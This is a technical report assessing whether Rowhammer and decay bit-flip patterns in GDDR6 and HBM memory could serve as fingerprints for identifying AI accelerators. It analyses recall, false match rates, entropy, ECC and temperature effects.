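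Taking the lowest score is sensible when the program can't choose its regions, but it gives different devices more chances to match by accident. If each fingerprint covers 64 regions, comparing two devices involves 4,096 region comparisons, so the false match rate is higher for two devices than for two regions. Returning to a known region would avoid this.

### Why accuracy looks better than recall

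Accuracy is the share of all comparisons that are correct, and most comparisons in such a test are between different devices. FP-Rowhammer's precision was 100%, so its only errors were genuine matches that it missed. It missed 2.94% of the genuine matches, and these misses made up 0.09% of all comparisons, so only about 3% of the comparisons were genuine matches. If each module supplied one additional fingerprint, there were roughly 3,200 comparisons, not far from the 2,762 that would result from comparing modules only within their own sets.

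The table shows what such a test would look like. The counts are an illustration, chosen to come close to the published percentages.

| | Declared a match | Declared different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same module | 95 | 3 | 98 |
| Different modules | 0 | 3,102 | 3,102 |

The accuracy is 99.91% (3,197 out of 3,200), and the recall is about 97% (95 out of 98). A system that always output "different" would still have an accuracy of 97% in this test, but its recall would be zero. A verifier should therefore look at the recall and the false match rate, and can mostly ignore the accuracy.

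This matters most for the fast version. The 99.91% accuracy and the measurement time of less than five seconds in the paper's abstract come from different versions of the method. The table gives times for measuring one region, which is enough only if the verifier already has references for the whole module.

| Time per region | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 3 minutes | 99.91% | 100% | 97.06% |
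| 9.92 seconds | 99.27% | 95.96% | 84.61% |
| 4.54 seconds | 99.09% | 95.33% | 83.84% |

Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, but the fastest version misses about one genuine match in six, compared with one in 34 for the slowest. Nearly one in 20 of its reported matches is wrong, whereas the slowest version made no false matches. If the percentages cover all comparisons together, the false match rate is about 2 in 1,000. Speed matters for logging in to a website, one of the uses Venugopalan and colleagues had in mind, but an inspector can easily spare three minutes.

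### How many patterns are possible?

No test can cover every device, so researchers also estimate uniqueness by counting the possible patterns. The usual measure is entropy, in bits. Ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns, and a million devices need about 20 bits. If k out of N cells flip and every combination is equally likely, the entropy is

H = log₂ C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells from N. The 7.6 million possible patterns in the 64-cell example amount to about 23 bits.

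Venugopalan and colleagues assume the world has a trillion memory modules with a million rows each. Telling those 10¹⁸ rows apart requires about 60 bits. A row in their DDR4 modules has 65,536 cells, so one flip gives 16 bits and five flips give 73. A region with the average of 711 flips would have more than 7,700 bits, far more than the 60 needed. Schaller and colleagues used the same formula for their DDR2 boards and found at least 0.192 bits per cell, or about 200,000 bits for a 128-kilobyte region.

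Having more possible patterns than devices doesn't guarantee uniqueness, because the patterns arise at random during manufacturing. Two devices can match by chance, just as two people in a small group often share a birthday. A million devices would therefore need about 40 bits, rather than 20, to make a duplicate unlikely. Thousands of bits are available, so the difference hardly matters.

The assumptions behind the formula matter more. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that flips are independent, both within a module and between modules, and that the same hammering always flips the same bits. Their own experiments contradict the last assumption. Schaller and colleagues assume that flips are spread evenly over the region, but *HammerSim* (2026) reports tests on several memory modules in which some areas were much more vulnerable than others.

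An uneven distribution of flips probably wouldn't make the fingerprint unusable by itself. If two modules each flip 711 of 524,288 cells and the flips are spread evenly, they will share about one flipped cell on average. If a design quirk confined all flips to the same 1% of cells in every module, the two would share about 96 flipped cells and have a Jaccard index of about 0.07. Fingerprints from different modules would then be more alike, but each would still have around 3,000 bits of entropy.

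The greater danger is that modules of the same design, or from the same production batch, have many of the same weak cells. Başer and colleagues found that chip design significantly affected uniqueness. Two of the five DDR4 designs they tested produced noticeably more similar fingerprints across devices, though these were just as repeatable as the rest. Fingerprints from neighbouring groups of rows within one chip were also correlated, so measuring more rows added less information than the formula implies. Their fingerprint didn't use Rowhammer, so the size of the effect may differ for Rowhammer fingerprints, but independence needs to be tested for each memory design.

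Venugopalan and colleagues tested uniqueness directly on 3,611 regions from 36 identical DDR4 modules. Eight regions produced no bit flips, and the other 3,603 each produced a different set. They report this as 12 bits of entropy, the most measurable with a sample of this size. The 7,700-bit figure is an extrapolation from this sample.

The check is also easier to pass than it sounds, because two sets count as different if they disagree on a single cell. By that standard, two measurements of the same region usually differ too. A verifier has to accept imperfect matches, so it matters whether two devices' sets are ever similar enough to be accepted as a match. The comparisons among the 98 modules are better evidence on this, although there are far fewer of them than a registry would need.

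### What no false matches can prove

A test with no false matches only puts an upper limit on the false match rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false matches in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n comparisons without a false match, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/n (the "rule of three").

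For 3,000 comparisons, roughly the size of the FP-Rowhammer test, the upper limit on the false-match rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. An investigator who compared a seized accelerator with a registry of one million could get up to 1,000 false candidates, perhaps along with the right one. The true number could be far lower, and the entropy argument suggests it is, but the test can't rule out 1,000.

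Even this limit is optimistic, because the comparisons weren't independent. They reused the same 98 modules, so one module with an unusually common pattern would affect every comparison it was in. If each module were used only once, there would be 49 pairs, and the rule of three would give a limit of 6%. The limit the evidence supports is somewhere between these two figures.

A test would need about three million comparisons without an error to show that a search of one million records would produce no more than one false candidate on average. Comparing every pair among about 2,450 devices of the same model would supply that many, though the comparisons would not be independent. A chip manufacturer or a large cloud provider could measure that many devices, but buying them would be a large expense for a university laboratory.

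Combining patterns from several memory chips on one accelerator would also reduce false matches. If two chips each had a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would match the same wrong record only once in a million comparisons. But chips on one accelerator may come from the same production batch, so their errors may not be independent. Requiring every chip to match would also lower the recall, to about 91% for three chips with 97.06% recall each. A verifier could instead accept a match on most of the chips.

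A search can also rank the candidates. Li and colleagues first compare a new fingerprint with one stored fingerprint from each known device. If none is similar enough, they treat the device as new. If several are, they compare the new fingerprint with all those stored for these candidates and choose the best match. In another test, they replaced two of their eight computers and correctly identified both replacements as new. Ranking can shorten a long list of candidates, but the threshold is still necessary because an unregistered accelerator will always have a closest match in the registry.

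The same false match rate does far less harm when the verifier only has to confirm one claimed identity, as the table shows.

| False match rate | Chance that a different device passes as the claimed one | Average false candidates among 1 million records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 (estimate for the fastest FP-Rowhammer version) | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (upper limit after 3,000 independent comparisons without an error) | 0.1% | 1,000 |
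| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

An operator who swapped a declared accelerator for another of the same model would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Recall is the larger problem for this task. In a data centre with 10,000 legitimate accelerators, a recall of 97.06% would leave about 294 unrecognised, and the fastest version would leave about 1,600. Remeasuring the unrecognised accelerators would identify many of them if the failures were random, but not if some modules' patterns are too faint or unsteady to match.

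## Does the memory in AI accelerators produce usable bit flips?

Some accelerator memory produces usable bit flips. Researchers have produced them on several NVIDIA workstation cards with GDDR6, in numbers that now approach those of DDR4. But the accelerators in large AI data centres mostly use HBM, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published any Rowhammer flips from HBM in a working accelerator. Researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 on laboratory boards, but under conditions that an inspector could not easily recreate on a deployed machine.

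### GDDR6 on workstation cards

The first evidence of bit flips in accelerator memory came from one card, an RTX A6000 workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. *GPUHammer*, a University of Toronto study, tested four banks on each of three GPUs with ECC off, for 30 hours per bank. The A6000 produced eight flips, with at least one in every bank tested. A laptop RTX 3080, also with GDDR6, produced none. The A6000 refreshes its memory about every 23 milliseconds, more often than most computers do, so a disturbed cell has less time to lose its charge.

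Eight flips could in principle distinguish a very large number of cards. Four banks of an A6000 hold about 4.3 billion cells, and choosing eight of them at random gives about 240 bits of entropy, while distinguishing a million devices takes only about 40. The flips weren't quite random, since seven of the eight fell on the same three of the eight possible positions within a byte. That reduces the entropy by a bit or two per flip, which still leaves more than 200 bits. However, such a short list is fragile and slow to collect. If two cells fail to flip at the next inspection, a quarter of the pattern is gone, and finding the eight took 120 hours.

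Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, tested 17 A6000s and eight cards of the successor model, the RTX 6000 Ada. Sixteen of the A6000s had bit flips, and none of the newer cards did. Those 16 averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte, with a range of 233 to 4,051. These rates come from small samples. Going by the hourly figures, each six-hour test found between 7 and 123 flips in roughly 30 megabytes of memory.

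The number of bit flips found depends heavily on the measurement method. On one A6000, Hu and colleagues' newer method found 379 flips in four banks where GPUHammer's found 11. The two methods also rank cards differently. Of the 16 cards, one had the third-highest flip rate by the newer method and the fourth-lowest by GPUHammer's. A verifier would have to use the same method at enrolment and at every later inspection, or use a comparison that tolerates lists of very different lengths.

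Other teams tested more cards in 2026. The GeForge study found 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). *GPUThor* reports the largest numbers. It tested four banks on each of four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation and found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with a high of 550,000 per gigabyte that it cites for DDR4. It also converts earlier A6000 results to flips per gigabyte, including those from GeForge and another 2026 study, GPUBreach.

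Flips per gigabyte are hard to relate to a fingerprint, so the last column of the table shows how much memory a verifier would have to test to find 711 flips, the average for one region in the DDR4 tests by Venugopalan and colleagues.

| Measurement | GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Memory to test for 711 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | 44 GB |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | 40 GB |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | 16 GB |
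| Hu and colleagues | 16 A6000s (average) | 1,032 | 0.7 GB |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 | 10 MB |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 | 10 MB |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 | 6 MB |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 | 2 MB |

At GPUHammer's rate, the verifier would have to test nearly the whole card, which would take more than a year at 30 hours per bank. A few megabytes are enough at GPUThor's rate, so a shortage of flips is no longer the obstacle, at least on these four models.

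A fingerprint also needs the same cells to flip again, and there is some evidence that they do. GPUHammer reports triggering all eight of its flips again in later tests, and Hu and colleagues revisited the flips on their 16 cards. But neither team reported recall or how much the lists from different cards overlap. Sixteen cards of the same model would allow 120 comparisons between different devices. Researchers studying attacks have little reason to make these comparisons, because an attacker can use a flip whether or not another card has the same one.

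Larger tests are expensive. According to the *GPUHammer* project's website, GPU memory is soldered in place, so researchers can't swap modules in one machine as they do with DDR4. Every additional sample is a whole card, which can cost thousands of dollars. But measuring the same region twice is easier on a GPU, because NVIDIA's driver consistently places large blocks of data in the same physical memory, whereas a program on a desktop computer can't choose which region it gets.

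### GDDR cards that did not flip

Even among cards with GDDR memory, many have produced no bit flips in tests. *GPUThor* reports none on a laptop RTX 3080, an RTX 4090, the Ada-generation workstation cards, or NVIDIA's A10, L4 and L40 data-centre cards. The processor generation doesn't fully explain this, because the A10 and RTX 3080 are Ampere cards, like the four that produced flips. The researchers suspect that the other cards have different built-in defences or memory that isn't vulnerable. Tom's Hardware also reports unsuccessful tests on cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7, which are both faster than GDDR6.

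The memory's manufacturer may matter too. All 25 cards that Hu and colleagues tested had Samsung memory, so their results don't cover other suppliers' chips.

Better methods could produce bit flips on some of the cards that have shown none so far. The published rate for the A6000 rose from 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in little over a year, with no change in the card. For now, a verifier who relied on Rowhammer could measure a few Ampere models but would find no flips on most of the others.

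### HBM in working accelerators

Only two published tests cover HBM in working accelerators, and neither found any flips. *GPUHammer* tested an A100 with HBM2e, and *GPUThor* tested an A30 with HBM2, both of which are data-centre GPUs.

The A100 result is weak evidence because the same method produced only eight flips on an A6000, a GPU model that later yielded more than 114,000 per gigabyte. Researchers tested the A30 with a much stronger method, but they covered only one gigabyte and had developed the method by studying the defences in GDDR6, which may differ from those in HBM.

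GPUHammer's researchers suggest several possible reasons for the A100's zero. Each would mean something different for a fingerprint:

- HBM2e cells may be harder to disturb. Rowhammer would then reveal few weak cells, and a verifier would need another source of flips, such as decay.
- The memory may have a defence that the test did not get past. The weak cells would still be there, and someone able to switch the defence off, perhaps the manufacturer, could measure them.
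- On-die ECC may have repaired the flips before the software could see them. The pattern would then exist, but only in a filtered form.

Nobody can tell from the published tests which of these applies, or whether several do.

No flip counts appear to be public for the newer H100 and H200, Blackwell accelerators with HBM, or AMD's MI300X. The *GPUHammer* website lists the H100 as currently unaffected because on-die ECC "likely masks" single flips, but this is an inference rather than a test result. AMD's December 2025 bulletin on *GPUHammer* names the Radeon product lines that use GDDR6 and recommends ECC. It contains no measurements and doesn't mention the Instinct family, which includes the MI300X.

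Newer HBM may also be better protected against bit flips. Hu and colleagues note that the HBM3 standard includes refresh management, a feature that gives the memory extra time to refresh its rows when programs access them heavily. The feature helps only if the memory controller uses it, and according to research they cite, processors with DDR5 don't use it.

### HBM2 on laboratory boards

Laboratory tests show that HBM contains weak cells. Olgun and colleagues tested six HBM2 chips (each a whole stack of dies) on FPGA boards, whose reprogrammable hardware let the team use its own memory controller. Every row they tested in all six chips had bit flips. When the cells stored the data that produced flips most easily, the average share that flipped ranged from 0.80% to 1.28% across the chips. In the worst row, 247 of the 8,192 bits flipped.

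A gigabyte contains about 8.6 billion cells, so at these rates it would yield roughly 70 to 110 million flips. GPUThor tested a gigabyte of HBM2 on the A30 and found none.

Much of this gap probably comes from the test conditions. Olgun and colleagues wanted to study the cells themselves, so they removed the memory's normal protections. They did not refresh the memory during a test, which also disabled its known Rowhammer defences, because those act during refresh. They also switched off ECC. They finished each test within 32 milliseconds so that decay wouldn't add flips.

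In a deployed accelerator, by contrast, the memory controller is part of the processor and refreshes the HBM continuously, the defences stay active, and ECC corrects errors as they occur. A visiting inspector can't replace the controller with a laboratory one, and nobody appears to have shown publicly that software can suspend refresh on a data-centre GPU. The laboratory result therefore shows that bit flips can be measured in HBM2, but not that a verifier could measure them in a deployed accelerator.

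The study also gives only indirect evidence that each chip has its own pattern, because it reports how many cells flipped but not how much their positions overlap between chips. The chips' average flip rates differed, but the largest difference is hard to interpret. The chip with the highest rate was on a different model of board from the other five, was the oldest, and was the only one with a heater, which held it at 82 °C. Any of these could explain part of the difference. Most of these complications do not affect the differences between channels within a chip, which were larger.

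Olgun and colleagues released their raw data, so other researchers could check whether the bit-flip positions differ between chips, as they do in DDR4. Six chips give only 15 pairs to compare, which is enough to reveal a serious lack of uniqueness but far too few to show that the false match rate is low.

A good bit-flip pattern measured on a laboratory board might not carry over to an accelerator. *Leveraging Rowhammer for Physically Unique and Non-tamperable Device Identification* (2025) describes a fingerprint based on the statistical distribution of errors in swappable memory modules, and reports that this distribution also depends on other parts of the computer, such as the memory controller. Moving a module to another machine therefore doesn't transfer the fingerprint. A list of exact positions may depend less on the controller than a statistical summary does, but it would be safer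 to enrol HBM in the finished accelerator than on a test board.

Decay, the other possible source of a pattern, also flips bits in HBM2. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports that four HBM2 chips, again tested in a laboratory, lost bits after one, two or four seconds without refresh. The paper mainly studies a different effect, in which activity in one row disturbs cells that share its bitlines. This effect produced 1.61 times as many flips as decay alone after one second, and 2.43 times as many after four.

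Rowhammer defences do not prevent a decay measurement, and the wait of a few seconds is short enough for an inspection. But the verifier would have to stop refresh, which was easy with the laboratory's controller and may be impossible on a commercial accelerator without the manufacturer's help. A manufacturer could perhaps add a test mode that pauses refresh in a small part of the memory, although no such feature appears to be public.

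### What ECC hides

On GDDR6 cards, ECC hides almost all of the bit-flip pattern. According to *GPUThor*, the A6000's ECC can repair only one flipped bit in each 16-byte block, so a flip escapes repair only if there is another in the same block.

This should be rare. If n flips land at random among B blocks, the number of blocks that receive two is about

n² / (2B)

A bank of the A5000 has about 4.2 million blocks and averaged 23,597 flips, so the formula predicts about 66 blocks with two flips. The researchers found an average of about 77. Across all 16 banks on the four cards, the formula predicts about 335 such blocks, and the researchers found 387, plus two blocks with three flips. ECC would have repaired more than 99.5% of the roughly 188,600 flips in the 16 banks.

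The close agreement is also mildly encouraging for fingerprinting, because it suggests that weak cells in GDDR6 don't cluster much within blocks. This is consistent with flips being independent, as the entropy estimates assume. Cards of the same model could still share some of their weak cells.

The researchers could test this directly only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards did not let customers turn ECC on. With ECC on, four banks produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it failed to detect. With ECC off, the same card had averaged about 57,000 flips per four banks.

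Those 94 errors would make a poor fingerprint. Finding them took about a day per bank, and each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. The card also normally replaces the affected row with a spare, so the measurement would alter the memory it was meant to identify. Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can stop only the program that hit the error, but the measurement in progress would still be lost.

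The wrong bits also did not always match the cells that had failed. Each error began with two flipped bits, but the failed attempt at repair often changed others, leaving between 2 and 13 wrong bits, about five on average. The extra ones always appeared at the same distance from the original two, whatever data the memory held, so the pattern should still be repeatable.

### What the error counters reveal

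When ECC repairs a flip, the card adds one to a counter that any user can read. The counter shows that the card has weak cells and gives some idea of how many flipped, but not where they are, because the card doesn't record the position of a repaired bit. The driver does log the location of an error that ECC can't repair, down to the byte.

Even the error count is unreliable. *GPUThor* reports that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, but a single bank of the A6000 averaged 14,311 flips with ECC off, so the counter would fill up before a verifier had finished one bank. The count can also be wrong when a block has three flips. The card may mistake them for a single error, change a fourth bit to correct it and record a successful correction, leaving all four bits wrong.

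ECC mostly slows a determined verifier rather than stopping one. GPUThor indirectly worked out the exact positions of flips that ECC had corrected on the A6000, which took about a day and a half per bank. A verifier who controls the machine can more easily turn ECC off, restart, take the fingerprint and turn ECC back on.

The operator controls the ECC setting, so they can easily hide the bit-flip pattern from a remote verifier by turning ECC on. GDDR6 cards normally come with it off because it reduces usable memory and speed. On the A6000, it uses 6.25% of the memory and, according to the *GPUHammer* website, can slow AI work by up to 10%. But NVIDIA now recommends turning ECC on to protect against Rowhammer, so the pattern may become harder to read on well-run machines.

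### On-die ECC in newer memory

An inspector can't turn off the on-die ECC in HBM3 and GDDR7, which runs all the time, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha. The GPU's own ECC then receives data that the on-die ECC has already corrected, so a counter that relied only on the GPU's ECC would miss the corrected flips.

In tests on older memory, on-die ECC made bit-flip patterns less predictable. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) measured how often individual cells flipped as hammering increased. In DDR3 and DDR4 chips, more than 97% of the cells flipped more often with more hammering, as expected. In LPDDR4 chips, which have on-die ECC, only about half did.

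The researchers attribute the difference to the correction code. Suppose moderate hammering makes two cells in a block fail and the code wrongly flips a third. Somewhat harder hammering makes another cell fail, so the code makes a different correction and no longer flips the third cell.

That could make FP-Rowhammer less reliable, because it relies on how often each cell flips. If the strength of the hammering varied slightly between enrolment and inspection, some flips could disappear and others appear, even though the cells had not changed. Nobody appears to have tested how serious this would be in HBM3, whose error-correcting code may behave differently from the one in LPDDR4.

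### Fingerprints from GPU memory

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a fingerprint or PUF based on HBM or any other DRAM attached to a GPU. For GDDR6, the remaining work is fairly ordinary. Someone would have to measure several dozen cards of one model twice and report the recall and false match rate, as Venugopalan and colleagues did for DDR4. For HBM, someone would first have to show that an accelerator in normal working order produces a repeatable pattern of flips.

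The nearest published design uses SRAM, a fast memory inside the processor that holds its data without refresh, rather than DRAM. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, found usable PUFs in the shared memory of NVIDIA GPUs. SRAM has no leaking capacitors, so these PUFs usually rely on the values its cells take at power-on. They identify the processor itself, which is what a regulator mainly wants to recognise.

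Tee and Happel fingerprinted the H200, a current data-centre accelerator with HBM3e memory. But they used small differences in how parts of the processor race to update a shared counter, not bit flips in the memory.

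## Do temperature and time change the fingerprint?

Temperature can change a DRAM fingerprint so much that a verifier who enrols a device at one temperature may not recognise it at another. The effect of age is less clear, because tests of bit-flip fingerprints have lasted only days or weeks, while an accelerator may run for years. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary computer memory, not GPU memory.

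### Twice as many flips for every ten degrees

Schaller and colleagues tested their Rowhammer PUF, which hammers memory while refresh is off, at three temperatures. They used PandaBoards, whose DDR2 memory normally runs at about 40 °C, and measured a region of roughly a million cells.

| Temperature | Average number of flips | Share of cells | Lowest Jaccard index between readings at this temperature |
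|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 32,904 | 3.1% | 0.966 |
| 50 °C | 65,431 | 6.2% | 0.981 |
| 60 °C | 132,450 | 12.6% | 0.985 |

The number of flips doubled with each step, most likely because heat speeds up decay. The Jaccard index (cells that flipped in both measurements divided by cells that flipped in either) stayed above 0.96 throughout. Schaller and colleagues concluded that the PUF was stable enough to use at higher temperatures.

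This is true only if the verifier enrols and checks the device at the same temperature. The study does not compare readings taken at different temperatures, but the average counts limit how similar they could be. In the best case, every cell that flipped at 40 °C would flip again at 60 °C. The two readings would then share 32,904 cells out of 132,450:

J ≤ 32,904 / 132,450 ≈ 0.25

A verifier who required a score of 0.9 would accept the right board at a constant temperature and reject it after a change of 20 °C.

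The board might still be recognisable, because different boards would score even lower. If flips fall evenly across the region, a 40 °C reading from one board and a 60 °C reading from another would have an index of about 0.03 by chance. A threshold between 0.03 and 0.25 could in principle distinguish the same board from a different one, but 0.25 is the highest index the same board could reach, and real readings could fall well below it.

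Li and colleagues' score divides the number of shared cells by the length of the new list. It would also help if the verifier enrolled the board at 60 °C and checked it at 40 °C. The right board could then score up to 1, and a wrong one would score about 0.13 by chance. But this works only if the cells that flip at 40 °C also flip at 60 °C.

A year later, several of the same researchers concluded in *Intrinsic Run-Time Row Hammer PUFs* (Anagnostopoulos, Arul and colleagues, 2018) that the method could be secure enough for commercial devices "if its dependency on temperature is mitigated".

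### Cells with their own temperature range

When Rowhammer is the only cause of flips, heat makes some cells easier to flip and others harder. *A Deeper Look into RowHammer's Sensitivities* (2021) reports tests on 248 DDR4 and 24 DDR3 chips from four manufacturers, at nine temperatures from 50 to 90 °C. The researchers switched off refresh but kept each test too short for decay to cause any flips.

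Depending on the manufacturer, 98.0% to 99.2% of vulnerable cells flipped at every tested temperature between the lowest and highest at which they flipped at all. Between 9.6% and 29.8% of vulnerable cells flipped at all nine tested temperatures, while about 2% flipped only within a range of 5 °C or less.

The total number of flips rose with temperature in three manufacturers' chips and fell in the fourth's. The researchers suspect that tiny defects that trap electric charge are responsible. In a computer simulation they cite, a cell is most vulnerable at one temperature and harder to flip above or below it. If that temperature differs from cell to cell, heating a chip would add some flips and remove others.

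The cells that flip at every temperature would make the best fingerprint, and there should be enough of them. If only a tenth of the 711 flips in an average FP-Rowhammer region were insensitive to temperature, those 71 would still provide about 1,000 bits of entropy, far more than a registry needs. But the verifier would have to measure each device at several temperatures to identify these cells.

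In *SpyHammer*, Orosa, Rührmair and colleagues (2022) studied much smaller temperature changes, testing 12 DDR4 modules from 50 to 95 °C in 1 °C steps, with 20 repetitions at each step. They wanted to show that a program could use bit flips to spy on a computer's temperature, which might reveal, for example, when a server is busy. The flip rate rose with temperature in modules from Micron, SK Hynix and Nanya, and fell in Samsung's. It barely changed between repetitions at the same temperature. After measuring a module in advance, they could infer its temperature to within 2.5 °C about nine times out of ten.

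The flip rate is a good indicator of temperature, but it does not distinguish modules well. Modules of the same model mostly followed the same curve, and some had nearly the same rate. However, one Micron module had about 2.5 times as many flips as another with the same model number and production week. A verifier could perhaps use the rate to estimate the memory's temperature and then choose a suitable reference.

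Orosa and colleagues also found cells that flipped at only one of the 46 temperatures. Every module had at least 18 such cells for each temperature in a 192-megabyte region. Some may be unreliable, because a cell qualified if it flipped once in ten repetitions at one temperature and never at any other. The study doesn't report how much the full lists of flipped cells overlap from one degree to the next, which a verifier would most want to know.

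In *Spatial Variation-Aware Read Disturbance Defenses*, Yağlıkçı, Tuğrul and colleagues (2024) compared 5,000 rows of DDR4 at 50 and 80 °C and found that the overall flip rate varied by less than 0.5%. This doesn't show that the fingerprint is stable, because the total could stay the same while some cells stopped flipping and others started.

Above 85 °C, a working machine must also refresh its DDR4 memory twice as often, so hammering has half as long to disturb a cell before the next refresh. The laboratory tests ran with refresh off, so this did not affect them, but it might affect an inspector's reading of a very hot machine.

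### Enrolling at several temperatures

Fingerprinting schemes usually handle temperature changes by storing several references for each device, taken at different temperatures. Başer and colleagues recommend this for their DDR4 fingerprint, which they generate by opening several rows at once. When they enrolled a module at 50 °C and checked it at 55, 60, 70 and 85 °C, the lowest similarity score fell with each increase.

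The number of references a verifier needs depends on how quickly the pattern changes. Suppose the number of flips doubles every 10 °C, as it did on the PandaBoards, and every cell that flips at a lower temperature also flips at a higher one. The highest possible Jaccard index for two readings d degrees apart is then

J = 2^(−d/10)

| Difference in temperature | Highest possible Jaccard index |
|---|---|
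| 1 °C | 0.93 |
| 2 °C | 0.87 |
| 5 °C | 0.71 |
| 10 °C | 0.50 |
| 20 °C | 0.25 |

With references 10 °C apart, a later reading is at most 5 °C from the nearest one, so the worst-case ceiling is 0.71. Raising that ceiling to 0.93 would require a reference every 2 °C, or 21 references from 40 to 80 °C. At two minutes per reading, this would take 42 minutes for one memory region, plus the time to heat the device. A verifier could probably use fewer references and a lower threshold, as long as different devices score close to zero.

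Each extra reference also adds a chance of a false match. With 21 references per device, searching a million devices takes 21 million comparisons. The verifier can avoid this by measuring the memory's temperature and comparing the fingerprint only with references taken at the nearest temperatures. HBM2 has a built-in temperature sensor, which Olgun and colleagues read during their tests.

An inspector could instead try to reproduce the original temperature. Three of the HBM2 chips that Olgun and colleagues tested had no heater, but their temperature varied by no more than 2 °C over 24 hours of continuous testing in a temperature-controlled room. An accelerator's temperature also depends on its workload, so the inspector would have to run the same workload each time and wait for the temperature to settle.

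Some DRAM fingerprints are much less sensitive to heat. *CODIC* (2021) compared three designs on 136 DDR3 and DDR3L chips between 30 and 85 °C. Two of them, including CODIC's own, gave very similar responses even when the temperature changed by 55 °C, while the third was far more sensitive. However, none of the three relies on Rowhammer or on waiting for cells to decay. CODIC's design also requires new functions inside the memory chip, so it could not identify accelerators already in use.

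### Processor speed

Venugopalan and colleagues did not test whether FP-Rowhammer withstands changes in temperature, because the ambient temperature hardly varied. They did test changes in processor speed. A slower processor accesses memory less often, so it hammers each row less before the next refresh.

Lowering the processor speed from 3.6 GHz to 2.8 GHz reduced the number of bit flips by a factor of about 100 on average across all 98 DDR4 modules. Matching fingerprints taken at the two speeds gave 81.56% recall and 94.2% precision, compared with 97.06% and 100% in the main test. At 81.56% recall, about 1,840 of 10,000 legitimate accelerators would go unrecognised.

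The Jaccard method did far worse, with a recall of 20.09%, although it made no false matches. The low recall is unsurprising because the index can't exceed 0.01 when one list is 100 times as long as the other. FP-Rowhammer probably did better because it gives the most weight to the cells that flip most reliably, and these tend to be the ones that still flip at low speed.

Having many flips gives some protection against such changes. When the researchers used a less effective hammering method, only 10 modules produced any flips at the higher speed, and none of those 10 did at the lower speed. Recall fell to 9%. Ordinary background work was less of a problem, since in a test of ten modules, fingerprints taken with a word processor or an online video running all matched those taken with nothing else running.

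An inspector can set the processor to the same speed at every visit, but a remote verifier may not know what speed it ran at. GPUs also change speed with their workload, but nobody appears to have published a similar test on one.

### Random changes between readings

Two readings can differ even when temperature and speed stay the same, partly because a row's threshold (the amount of hammering needed for its first flip) changes unpredictably. Olgun and colleagues, who call this variable read disturbance, found that a row's threshold can vary by a factor of up to 3.5. One row's lowest threshold did not appear until measurement 94,467 of 100,000.

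For a single reading, the variation matters mainly for cells whose threshold is close to the strength of the hammering. A cell flips every time if the hammering is always stronger than its threshold, and never flips if the hammering is always weaker. If the hammering is stronger only some of the time, whether the cell flips depends on chance.

In another DDR4 experiment, the same researchers measured each row's threshold five times and took the lowest value. They then hammered the row 10,000 times at 10% below that value, which should have caused no flips. Up to five different cells per row flipped at least once. A single reading can therefore include cells that will rarely flip again and miss others that usually do.

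Repeated readings largely solve this problem. A single reading will miss a cell that flips half the time in one case out of two, but eight independent readings will all miss it only once in 256 cases. If a cell's true flip probability is p, the typical error in estimating it from n readings is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a cell that flips half the time, the standard error of the estimated flip probability is about 0.18 after eight readings and 0.05 after 100. Eight readings are therefore enough to distinguish most cells that flip reliably from those that flip occasionally, but not to measure their flip probabilities precisely.

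Olgun and colleagues tested a row in one HBM2 chip and found that its thresholds formed two separate clusters. An average would describe neither cluster well, so recording how often each cell flips may be better for HBM.

Averaging can't correct for a change in temperature, because the change affects all the readings in the same way. A hundred readings at 40 °C would measure the pattern there very precisely, but the pattern at 60 °C could still be quite different. The random variation also depends on temperature. In one Micron DDR4 design, a single measurement of a typical row's threshold was 6% above the row's lowest value when measured at 50 °C and 7% above it at 80 °C. For the most variable row, the gap grew from 22% to 29%. The chips showed no consistent trend with temperature, so a verifier couldn't apply a standard correction.

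### Ageing

No published test appears to have followed a bit-flip fingerprint for even a year, although Schaller and colleagues called for ageing experiments on the Rowhammer PUF in 2017. Venugopalan and colleagues checked ten DDR4 modules over ten days and found no decline. Their four-week test also involved removing and refitting modules, so it can't isolate the effect of time. *Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* reports that a fingerprint based on reading memory too quickly did not change significantly in 30 days. It also says that longer ageing may have stronger effects, and that a verifier might occasionally need to take a new reference.

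The most direct evidence on Rowhammer comes from a single DDR4 module. Yağlıkçı and colleagues hammered it for 68 days at 80 °C and compared its rows' thresholds before and after. In one group of rows, 0.4% flipped after a third less hammering than before. The strongest rows did not change, but some of the weakest did, which is a concern because a fingerprint consists of weak cells. Yağlıkçı and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Some of the change may have been random, since thresholds vary between measurements even without ageing.

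The longest DRAM test used start-up values, the data that some older chips contain when powered on, instead of bit flips. In *Towards Implementation of Robust and Low-Cost Security Primitives for Resource-Constrained IoT Devices*, Tehranipoor (2018) used heat to speed up the ageing of three chips and measured them from September 2014 to February 2016. Before ageing, 89% to 92% of their bits were stable across repeated start-ups. At the end, 82% to 88% were. In the least stable chip, the share of stable bits fell by almost ten percentage points in the first month and then fluctuated without a clear trend.

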